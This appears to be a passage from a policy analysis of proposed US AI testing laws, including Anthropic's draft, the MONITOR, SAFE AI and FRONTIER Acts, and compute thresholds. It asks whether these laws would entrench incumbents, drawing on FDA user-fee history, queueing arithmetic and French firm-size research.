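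Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support is consistent both with a slowdown serving their interests and with sincere worry.

### What Anthropic's draft bill would have done

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. Bullock predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

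Cheap, undemanding audits do little to keep new companies out of a market. If Bullock is right, complying with the draft would have cost a start-up less than complying with a serious testing regime, which is the opposite of what Sacks's version of the regulatory capture accusation implies.

The draft better fits another kind of capture, in which an industry obtains rules too weak to restrain it. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts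 as a safe model.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

A month before the leak, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent Senate leaders a list of minimum requirements (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Anthropic's draft made audits compulsory, though the evaluators' independence was doubtful, and it met neither of the other two requirements.

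Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after the government singled it out. The draft resembles a response to the June suspension. Anthropic said then that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A court hearing would have prevented another suspension based on verbal evidence. It would also have protected Anthropic's competitors, including any start-ups the law covered, from sudden orders.

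Neither text establishes what Anthropic wants. The October draft was an opening position in a negotiation, and after it was heavily criticized, Amodei proposed a plan in November that would give the government more power. In these texts, "regulatory capture" refers to two different complaints. Sacks fears that the rules will be too expensive for small companies, while the safety advocates fear that they will be too weak to bind large ones. Stricter rules would address the advocates' complaint but could cost small companies more.

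### Two ways to stop a release

Members of Congress had put forward two stronger proposals by early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Both proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and neither would override stronger state laws. In that respect they differ from the Senate draft that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September.

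The table compares them with Anthropic's draft and with the practice since June.

| Rule | Who tests the model | If officials make no decision | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The model stays off the market | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that meets the standards can go on sale | The Commerce Secretary |
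| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The model can go on sale | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Practice since June | Government, if the developer agrees | The model can go on sale | Officials, through requests or export controls |

The MONITOR Act follows the approach of the 1962 drug amendments, so a slow regulator would leave developers waiting. The wait would hurt an entrant with no other product most.

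The SAFE AI Act draft is closer to the 1938 drug law, because the government must act to stop a model that meets its standards. That should help entrants, but perhaps less than it appears, because evaluators would test models before release and a shortage of evaluators could delay a model even without a formal approval step. Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, says companies should show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That would put at least some of the burden of proof on the developer.

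The draft SAFE AI Act has two features that could weaken incumbents. Evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, so a leading company could no longer use a model freely in its own research while waiting to sell it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In Rogers's study of medical devices, liability burdened large firms most.

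Another provision could instead help the leaders, by letting CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A challenger can catch up only by improving faster than the leader. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some index, a challenger scores 80, and both improve by the maximum allowed, 10% per release. After five releases the leader scores 161 and the challenger 129, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 32. CAISI could avoid this by setting tighter bounds for the leaders, but the challengers would then depend on its willingness to treat companies differently.

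The draft SAFE AI Act's timetable would favor companies that are ready to release models early. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. At its pace since June, Anthropic could release about a dozen models in that time. A company that entered the market later would have to meet the full rules with its first product.

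Which companies the MONITOR Act covers could matter as much as its approval power. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had argued in September that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies. Taken literally, that would include firms with a handful of staff, so the effect on entrants would depend on how the law defined a covered company. The FRONTIER Act, a third bill, uses size tiers for this purpose.

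### How far the June cases can be taken

The June cases show that the government can stop the release of a leading American model without a licensing law, and that a report from another company can prompt it to do so. They also show that government control over releases does not always spare the leading developers. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such delays will happen or how long they will usually last.

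Both delays affected leading developers, but this is weak evidence against entrenchment. Officials were worried about the most capable models, which leading developers make, so the delays would have affected the same companies whether or not the system was harder on challengers.

A start-up that gave up on a model because it feared an unexplained export order would not appear in any of this evidence. Interviews with investors might reveal such cases, though investors who dislike regulation could exaggerate its effect.

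It is also hard to predict from the June cases how a statute would work. The government suspended Fable after its release, before the voluntary scheme existed, and during a wider dispute with Anthropic. A law with published standards and a right of appeal would probably be more predictable. It could also make occasional delays routine, an effect that can't be measured from the June cases.

Reviews of models from developers outside the leading group would provide better evidence. If one of these models crossed the NSA's threshold, researchers could compare its review time and release conditions with those of a leading developer's model of similar ability. If the six companies publish what they pay the auditors they have promised to hire, those figures could also replace the $10 million assumed here for a set of tests.

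## Fees: who pays for testing, and how fast it is done

According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, the FDA gets about half of its budget from user fees, which regulated companies pay to fund its reviews. These fees add to a small company's fixed costs, but they can also shorten its wait by paying for reviewers. Which effect is larger depends on how lawmakers divide the fees among companies and what happens when reviewers fall behind.

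### The bargain of 1992

In 1991, the average drug review took 33 months. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies and spend the money on reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). The 1997 renewal shortened the goal to 10 months. The FDA can meet the goal by either approving or rejecting a drug.

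The companies that pay the fees help to set the terms. Every five years, the FDA and the industry negotiate new fees and review goals, which Congress must then pass into law. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes the FDA's former lead negotiator as saying that the fees should benefit payers in a way that "exceeds the benefit to the general public".

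Companies paid fees for faster reviews, and reviews did become faster. The average review took 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and the median was below a year by 2018, according to Quartz. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added to its staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source, so Congress could probably have achieved the same speed with tax money.

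A start-up with nothing to sell gains a great deal from a faster decision. If it spends $3 million a month while it waits, cutting the review by 14 months saves it $42 million, about nine times the current application fee.

Faster reviews also reduced large firms' head start, measured in months. Doubling a firm's sales shortened its review by roughly 5% both before and after the 1992 law, but 5% is about 1.7 months of a 33-month review and 0.9 months of a 19-month one.

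### What a small drug company pays

In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit a drug application with clinical data and half as much for one without, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. After approval, it pays $416,857 a year for each strength of the drug, up to five per application.

The application fee is less than 3% of the $173 million that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated it costs to develop one successful drug. In the free-entry model, a cost increase of that size drove out no firms. But a start-up has to pay the fee when it submits its application, and by then it may have spent nearly all its money on trials.

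The FDA therefore waives the fee for a small business's first application. To qualify, the company must have fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market. The agency also counts the employees of affiliates, which are businesses that control the company, are controlled by it, or have the same owner, so a large drug company can't avoid the fee by applying through a small subsidiary.

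The small-business waiver covers a company's first application, but the company pays the full fee for its second even if it is still small, according to the FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business*. One waiver is enough for the many start-ups with only one drug, though it does not cover the annual fees.

A company can also ask for relief if a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. The FDA generally refuses such requests from companies with more than $20 million in working capital, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with $25 million in working capital would thus have to spend 18% of it on the application fee for a second drug. Small businesses that make medical devices pay a quarter of the standard fee, or $159,183 instead of $636,732 for a full application (RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*).

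Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, said that lower drug fees would be "a reduced barrier for small companies". According to FDA meeting notes, however, the changes under discussion for the 2027 law would halve the application fee only for companies that start phase 1 trials in the United States, and would limit the small-business waiver to companies based there. Congress would have to approve both changes (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The changes would help American entrants but raise the barrier for small foreign companies, which would lose the waiver.

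### Safety under a deadline

If deadlines make reviewers careless, approval is worth less as a certificate of quality, and a company without a reputation loses most.

Carpenter and two medical researchers found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons, or to need changes to their labels or manufacturing. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, confirmed that decisions cluster just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 study contained data errors and left out other influences on safety. Difficult applications also take longer to review, so drugs approved at the last moment may be riskier to begin with.

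Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, counted serious adverse reactions to drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. Drugs that were reviewed faster had more of these reactions, even after Olson adjusted for how widely patients used each drug and how novel it was. Once she accounted for review speed, user fees had little association with adverse reactions. This suggests that the risk came from faster review rather than from the agency's dependence on industry money.

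Earlier access to good drugs also saves lives. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that the user fee law had saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But such estimates of harm rely on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases. Graham and colleagues used patients' medical records to estimate in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx alone had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, of which about 44% were fatal. If each death took 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a loss of about 620,000 years.

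The FDA might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline, so one can't simply subtract the deaths attributed to it from the law's benefits. It is well established that the law sped up reviews, but its net effect on health remains uncertain.

### Generic drug fees and the 2017 law

Generic drug makers began paying user fees under a separate law in 2012. Under the original schedule, they paid a fee for each application and an annual fee for each factory. No annual fee varied with company size, and a small factory with one product could owe as much as a large one with many.

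The 2017 renewal added an annual fee for companies that own approved generics, with three tiers based on how many they own. It also ended the practice of charging two fees to a factory that makes both a drug's active ingredient and the finished product, according to the FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*. The table shows what companies of different sizes would pay at current rates.

| Approved generics | Tier | Annual company fee | Fee per approved generic |
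|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | $192,729 | $192,729 |
| 5 | Small | $192,729 | $38,546 |
| 6 | Medium | $770,916 | $128,486 |
| 19 | Medium | $770,916 | $40,575 |
| 20 | Large | $1,927,291 | $96,365 |
| 100 | Large | $1,927,291 | $19,273 |

A company with one generic pays a tenth as much as a company with a hundred, but ten times as much per product. The fee tiers also penalise growth, because a company that wins its sixth approval owes an extra $578,187 a year, which could exceed the profit on a minor drug.

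Companies can reduce their fees by giving up approvals. A generic that a company no longer sells still counts towards the company's fee tier unless it formally withdraws the approval. The FDA gives the example of a company with six approvals that withdraws one in time to return to the small tier. But such a withdrawal removes a competitor that could have resumed production if prices rose.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found significantly more entry and lower consumer prices after the 2017 law. Mulligan attributes this to lower regulatory barriers, and calculates that consumers gained more from competition than they lost from the weaker incentive to invent new drugs. Fee records also point to more entry. Citeline's *US FDA Generic Drug Applications Will Cost Less In FY 2020* reports that the FDA cut most generic fees for fiscal year 2020 because it expected more applications, factories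 and owners of approved generics to share the cost. The cuts saved large companies about $200,000 each.

The 2017 law changed the fees and also renewed the FDA's commitments on review times, and Mulligan's result does not separate the two effects. A rough calculation suggests that speed matters more for a drug with good sales. Suppose a new generic will earn a small company $2 million a year before fees. Approval six months sooner is worth $1 million, while the application fee is $375,684 and the annual fee is $192,729. The 2017 law changed only part of those fees, so the new schedule would have saved the company less than the full amount.

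For a drug that earns $300,000 a year, the six months are worth only $150,000. If it is the company's only product, the annual fee takes almost two-thirds of its earnings. Fees could therefore determine whether companies enter or stay in the smallest markets, even if faster review explains most of the entry elsewhere.

Researchers could test this by looking at companies near the fee tier boundaries. If unusually many companies stayed at exactly five or nineteen approvals after 2017, or withdrew approvals to return to those numbers, fees would be the likely cause, because faster review gives a company no reason to stop there. Exit from the market is also more informative about fees, because a company that already has approval gains nothing from faster review of that drug but still pays every year.

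### Dividing the bill among AI developers

The FDA's waiver spares a small drug company the fee, but the company still has to pay for its trials. If a government body tests AI models itself, user fees can also pay for the tests, so lawmakers could relieve a small AI developer of much more of its testing cost by waiving its fee.

New York has already passed a law that charges developers for oversight. From 1 January 2027, its RAISE Act will make large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million) pay a pro rata share of the costs of administering it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect the money, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers that don't pay on time can owe an extra $1,000 a day. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office will mainly receive disclosures, risk summaries and incident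 reports. It should therefore cost far less than a body that tests models.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, so what each developer pays depends on the measure used. Suppose an evaluator needs $100 million a year from ten developers. Nine have revenue of $5 billion each and one has $50 million. The table compares four ways to divide the bill, assuming each large developer submits four models a year and the small one submits one.

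| Basis for the fee | Each large developer pays | Share of its revenue | Small developer pays | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10 million | 0.20% | $10 million | 20% |
| Number of models submitted | $10.8 million | 0.22% | $2.7 million | 5.4% |
| Revenue | $11.1 million | 0.22% | $111,000 | 0.22% |
| Large developers only | $11.1 million | 0.22% | Nothing | 0% |

If the developers split the bill equally, the small developer would pay a fifth of its revenue. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the small developer would pay 99% less, and each large developer would pay about $1.1 million more, or 0.02% of its revenue. Exempting the small developer would add about another $12,000 to each large developer's payment. The large developers could hardly object to the cost of either method, and a fee proportional to revenue is no longer a fixed cost.

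Lawmakers would still have to decide whose revenue to count. Google, Meta and Amazon earn most of their money from businesses other than AI. If the fee depended only on AI revenue, they could credit AI sales to another division, and a company that gives away its model weights might owe almost nothing. The FDA's affiliate rule would prevent this by counting the revenue of the whole corporate group. The same rule could harm a start-up if its main investor is a technology giant with enough power to count as controlling it.

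A fixed budget also makes each developer's fee depend on how many others pay. Generic drug fees fell in 2020 because more companies were sharing the cost. But if five of the ten AI developers left the market, an equal share for each remaining developer would double to $20 million.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law published in June 2026, says that rules should not create unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Khan (2026) objects, in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the proposal doesn't say who would pay for compliance. Khan compares the proposed evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leading developers.

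### Developers that pay their own auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay their own auditors. Auditors would need a government licence, which they could lose if their work proved unreliable. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this model of independent verification, expects competition among auditors to improve their methods. Competition might also lower the price of an audit, which would help small developers most.

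But an auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare developers funding their own evaluators to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, which damaged public trust in those ratings. Khan raises the same concern about the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal, and suggests that developers rotate auditors or let someone independent choose them.

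This conflict of interest could also distort competition. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a leading developer and $500,000 from a start-up. It would lose twenty times as much by offending the leader, so it might be harsher on the start-up to show that it is strict. A regulator could reduce this temptation by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund that developers pay into according to their revenue.

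Nguyen and colleagues want AI companies to fund testing tools that every evaluator could use, but none of the work of writing safety standards. The tools would also help start-ups.

Auditors can compete only if there are enough of them, and Khan finds that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI. Leading developers could therefore hire most of the qualified people and drive up the price for everyone else. Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself if it had enough staff. Developers would then not be paying their own assessors.

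### Queues at a short-staffed evaluator

CAISI has had a budget of about $15 million. According to Khan, a draft House bill would imply about $100 million a year. Running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap. Khan expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts whom AI companies pay much more and setting up computers that can hold classified information.

An evaluator with too few staff will build up a queue even if it can, on average, keep pace with submissions. Suppose it can complete m reviews a year and developers submit s models, where m is larger than s. If submissions arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, a standard result from the mathematics of queues gives

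average time from submission to result = 12/(m − s) months.

With 15 submissions a year, this produces the following waits. The last column assumes that the evaluator finishes every review, however late.

| Reviews it can complete in a year | Average review | Average time including the queue | Unfinished after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.75 months | 12 months | 92% |
| 18 | 0.67 months | 4 months | 78% |
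| 20 | 0.6 months | 2.4 months | 66% |
| 30 | 0.4 months | 0.8 months | 29% |

Raising capacity by a quarter, from 16 to 20 reviews, cuts the average time by 80%. Real reviews probably vary less in length than the formula assumes, which would shorten the queue, but developers often release competing models close together, which would lengthen it. If m is smaller than s, the queue keeps growing until developers submit fewer models or the evaluator hires more people.

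In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, one month's delay cost a developer with no other product $83 million. That is far more than any share of a $100 million budget listed in the table of fees. Such a developer should prefer paying for a well-staffed evaluator to waiting for a cheap one.

Leading developers also submit more models, so an entrant's only model may have to wait behind several of theirs. With a fee for each submission, developers that add more models to the queue would pay more, but in the example this fee cost the small developer more than one based on revenue. The evaluator could combine revenue-based fees with a reserved place in the queue for each developer's first model.

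### When the deadline passes

A deadline can limit the wait, but its effect depends on what happens if the evaluator misses it. The FDA's deadlines are only goals, and a drug whose review runs late stays off the market. After more than a decade of mostly on-time decisions, the agency began missing its deadlines more often around 2021, according to Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*.

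OpenAI's proposal would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models, but CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was most overstretched. With a one-month deadline and capacity for 16 reviews, developers in the example could release 92% of their models before CAISI had finished evaluating them.

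Automatic release protects an entrant from an indefinite wait and lets it give investors a latest possible launch date. However, a model released this way has no completed evaluation. A bank might accept such a model from a developer it already knows but refuse one from a start-up, so missed deadlines could still favour incumbents.

Automatic release also weakens the incentive that made the 1992 bargain work. Drug companies gained from paying for more FDA reviewers because they could not sell a drug until the agency approved it. An AI developer that can release its model once the deadline passes gains much less from a faster evaluator, and may prefer to keep fees low and the evaluator understaffed.

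Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of immediate release. If it lasted 30 days, an entrant would still know the date by which it could launch, and developers would have a reason to pay for enough evaluators to avoid the extra month.

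## Compute, revenue and spending thresholds: who must be tested

Whether a testing law keeps out newcomers depends heavily on which developers it covers, because the others don't have to pay fees, hire auditors or wait for a decision. So far, lawmakers have mostly set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue and its spending on AI. These thresholds are easy to write into a statute, but they are based on size, which is becoming a poor indicator of what a model can do.

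### The lines in force and the lines proposed

Training computation is a count of arithmetic operations. For a language model, a common estimate is

operations = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. A model that uses 200 billion weights and learns from 67 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^25 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million.

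The table compares the main thresholds. The figures for the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) come from the text Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 and cover the previous 36 months.

| Rule | Training operations | Size of company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, large developers | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
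| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Any | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Above 10^26 | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, hire a yearly auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain an IVO |

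Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use revenue only to decide which developers count as large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the states' emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which legislators relied less on liability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The remaining differences are largely about who must write a framework and who checks it.

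The European threshold is ten times lower, but crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it is as capable as the models above it.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier federal draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan circulated in June. That draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, points out that a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained the most advanced models without being covered. The July text partly closed that gap by adding the lowest tier, which has no revenue test.

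Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, explained the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties differ in kind as well as number. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, which must explain how it uses a third party to assess its precautions. Only a very large developer has to retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate and reports to the government at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five companies in the top tier.

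Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the updated version would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Coverage depends on exact definitions, so the calculations below use the July text, and the final figures may differ.

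Suppose an IVO costs $20 million a year and the duties of a large developer cost $5 million. A company that has just crossed the threshold for "very large" spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the IVO would add 0.6% to its spending. A company that has just crossed the threshold for "large" spends about $333 million a year, so its duties would add 1.5%. If that company's revenue were $17 million a year, the duties would equal about 30% of it. But investors would be funding most of its spending, and an extra 1.5% is unlikely to decide whether they invest.

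Sacks's complaint about fixed costs that only big laboratories can absorb has little force against this bill, because the most expensive duty falls on companies that have already spent $10 billion. The weakness of the July text is that it misses some developers.

### Three invented developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies that sell or use their models in both America and Europe. The revenue and spending figures cover 36 months, and the revenue is spread evenly over that period.

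| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Largest training run | July FRONTIER Act | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $60 billion | $80 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Very large | Large | Covered |
| Birch | None | $2 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Lowest tier only | Covered, but not large | Covered |
| Cedar | $60 billion | $40 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

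Alder is over every line and owes every duty, including the IVO.

Birch spends twice the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a large developer, but it falls outside that tier because a company must meet the revenue threshold too, however much it spends. Birch therefore needs no safety framework or auditor. It must publish a report when it releases a model, but the only risk assessments the report must include are those done under a safety framework, which Birch may not have. If Birch keeps its models for its own research, it doesn't have to publish a report. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of its weights, within 72 hours.

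Birch can raise $2 billion, so it can afford a $5 million audit bill without an exemption. Although the exemption looks good for competition because it lets a newcomer build its first products without paying for audits, Birch's model used 60% as much computation as Alder's and could still be as dangerous.

Cedar is entirely exempt because the bill's size tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Its $60 billion in revenue is therefore irrelevant. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to restrict a model is limited to the same group of developers and models, so it would not apply to Cedar either. This exemption gives one large company a small cost advantage over another but does not help entrants.

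### Why computation is losing value as a proxy

Cedar is close to a real case. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

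In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, since the post said only "most". If they are, Anthropic would count as a frontier developer and have to meet the duties of its tier. But its models below the threshold would not be frontier models under the July text, so Anthropic could release one without the public report that a start-up would have to publish for a larger and possibly weaker model.

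Computation was a more useful proxy for capability when developers used similar methods, because a model with ten times the computation was nearly always more capable. Methods have since improved quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations to reach today will take C/6^t after t years.

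The rate may be much higher for a developer that repeats what a leader has already done. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, estimates it at sixtyfold a year. A commenter objected that this result comes mainly from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Sixtyfold is probably too high as a general rate, but it could be right for developers catching up with an inefficient leader.

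The table shows how long it would take for a capability that first needed 5 × 10^26 operations to fall below each line.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to fall to 10^26 (American laws) | Time to fall to 10^25 (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 11 months | 26 months |
| Sixtyfold | 5 months | 11 months |

A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover a new capability when a leading developer first reaches it, but would stop covering it within about a year, when smaller developers can reach it with less compute.

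As chips get cheaper, more small companies can cross a fixed compute threshold. The threshold can therefore become more burdensome for entrants while also missing more capable models.

Distillation makes the count even less informative. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model on the answers of one that took 5 × 10^26. The new model may gain much of the older model's ability, but under the July text, only the 2 × 10^25 would count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have addressed this by covering distilled models whose training cost more than $5 million.

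Start-ups that adapt open-weight models face the reverse problem. The July text counts the computation used in the original training run as well as any further training by the developer. If an open-weight model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, a start-up that spent $50,000 customising it would have a model above the threshold. Whether that would make the start-up a frontier developer depends on how officials read the phrase "has trained". European Commission guidelines from 2025 largely avoid this problem by treating a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. Here that would be 5 × 10^25 operations, far more than $50,000 would buy.

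None of these thresholds counts the computation used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts or works alongside copies of itself. Running a model is usually estimated to take two operations per weight for each token. For a model with 200 billion weights, a billion tokens of reasoning on one problem therefore take 4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/200,000 of the computation in a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations. A user can make a model much more capable this way with far less computation than a training threshold specifies. Counting this computation would be impractical because it depends on each user. Evaluators can instead test a model with as large a reasoning budget as a determined attacker could afford.

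### A threshold that can only rise

The July text would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. The regulator would have to review them at least every two years and set each one at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. In doing so, it would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware.

These instructions conflict. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the law passes will take 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. Reviewers should then conclude that the compute threshold needs to fall, but only Congress could lower it. The EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold. California's SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature but has a state department recommend updates each year.

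A one-way rule is defensible because it assures start-ups below the threshold that no official can bring them under the law later, and investors value that certainty. It also prevents incumbents from lobbying the regulator to lower the threshold to cover a rival that is catching up. Congress could keep most of that protection by letting the regulator lower the compute threshold but not change the revenue and spending thresholds. More models would then be covered, but the expensive duties would still apply only to rich companies.

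### French companies that stayed below 50 employees

Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. In France, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow stricter rules on layoffs. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this jump in regulation to study how a size threshold affects research.

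A successful invention usually makes a company grow. A company with 20 employees can grow a little without taking on new legal duties, but the same growth may push one with 48 over a threshold that brings a large new cost. If companies think ahead, those just below the threshold should therefore put less effort into inventing.

The study followed French companies over time and used patents to measure innovation. Larger companies are normally more likely to patent, but the share that patented fell sharply just below 50 employees. Companies just below that threshold might have differed from others in some unrelated way, so the study also examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Companies generally patented more after such a rise, but the response was much weaker among those just below 50 employees.

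Aghion and colleagues fitted a theoretical model to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the regulation worked like a tax of roughly 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%. About four-fifths of the loss came from each company innovating less, and the rest from the rule's effect on company sizes. The loss was equivalent to a 2.2% fall in consumption, not counting any gains to workers from the rules.

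The drop just below the threshold is the most reliable of these findings because it appears directly in the data. The 5.7% figure depends on the model describing the economy well, including companies far from the threshold.

The loss was confined to incremental innovation. A company that expected a breakthrough would grow so far past 50 employees that the threshold hardly affected its plans.

### Would AI developers hold back in the same way?

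Stopping just below a compute threshold would be easy, because a developer chooses the length of a training run in advance and can measure it precisely. Cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 sacrifices about as much capability as five or six weeks of algorithmic progress would add at the sixfold rate. Cutting a run of 5 × 10^26 to the same level sacrifices eleven months' worth, which few developers competing at the frontier would accept. As in France, a threshold is likely to prevent mainly the small steps across it.

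Under the July text, very large companies have the strongest reason to stay below 10^26 operations. A start-up that crosses that threshold must publish a report on each model and report incidents. A large company such as Cedar would go from having no duties to having all of them, including the IVO requirement. In France, the new costs fell on small companies as they grew, so their efforts to stay under the threshold tended to protect large competitors. Under the July text, the incentive would mainly affect how incumbents train their models.

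Staying under the threshold would also harm innovation less than it did in France, because a developer that wants the best model it can get from 9.9 × 10^25 operations has a reason to improve its algorithms. But safety would suffer, because developers would build capable models that the law does not cover.

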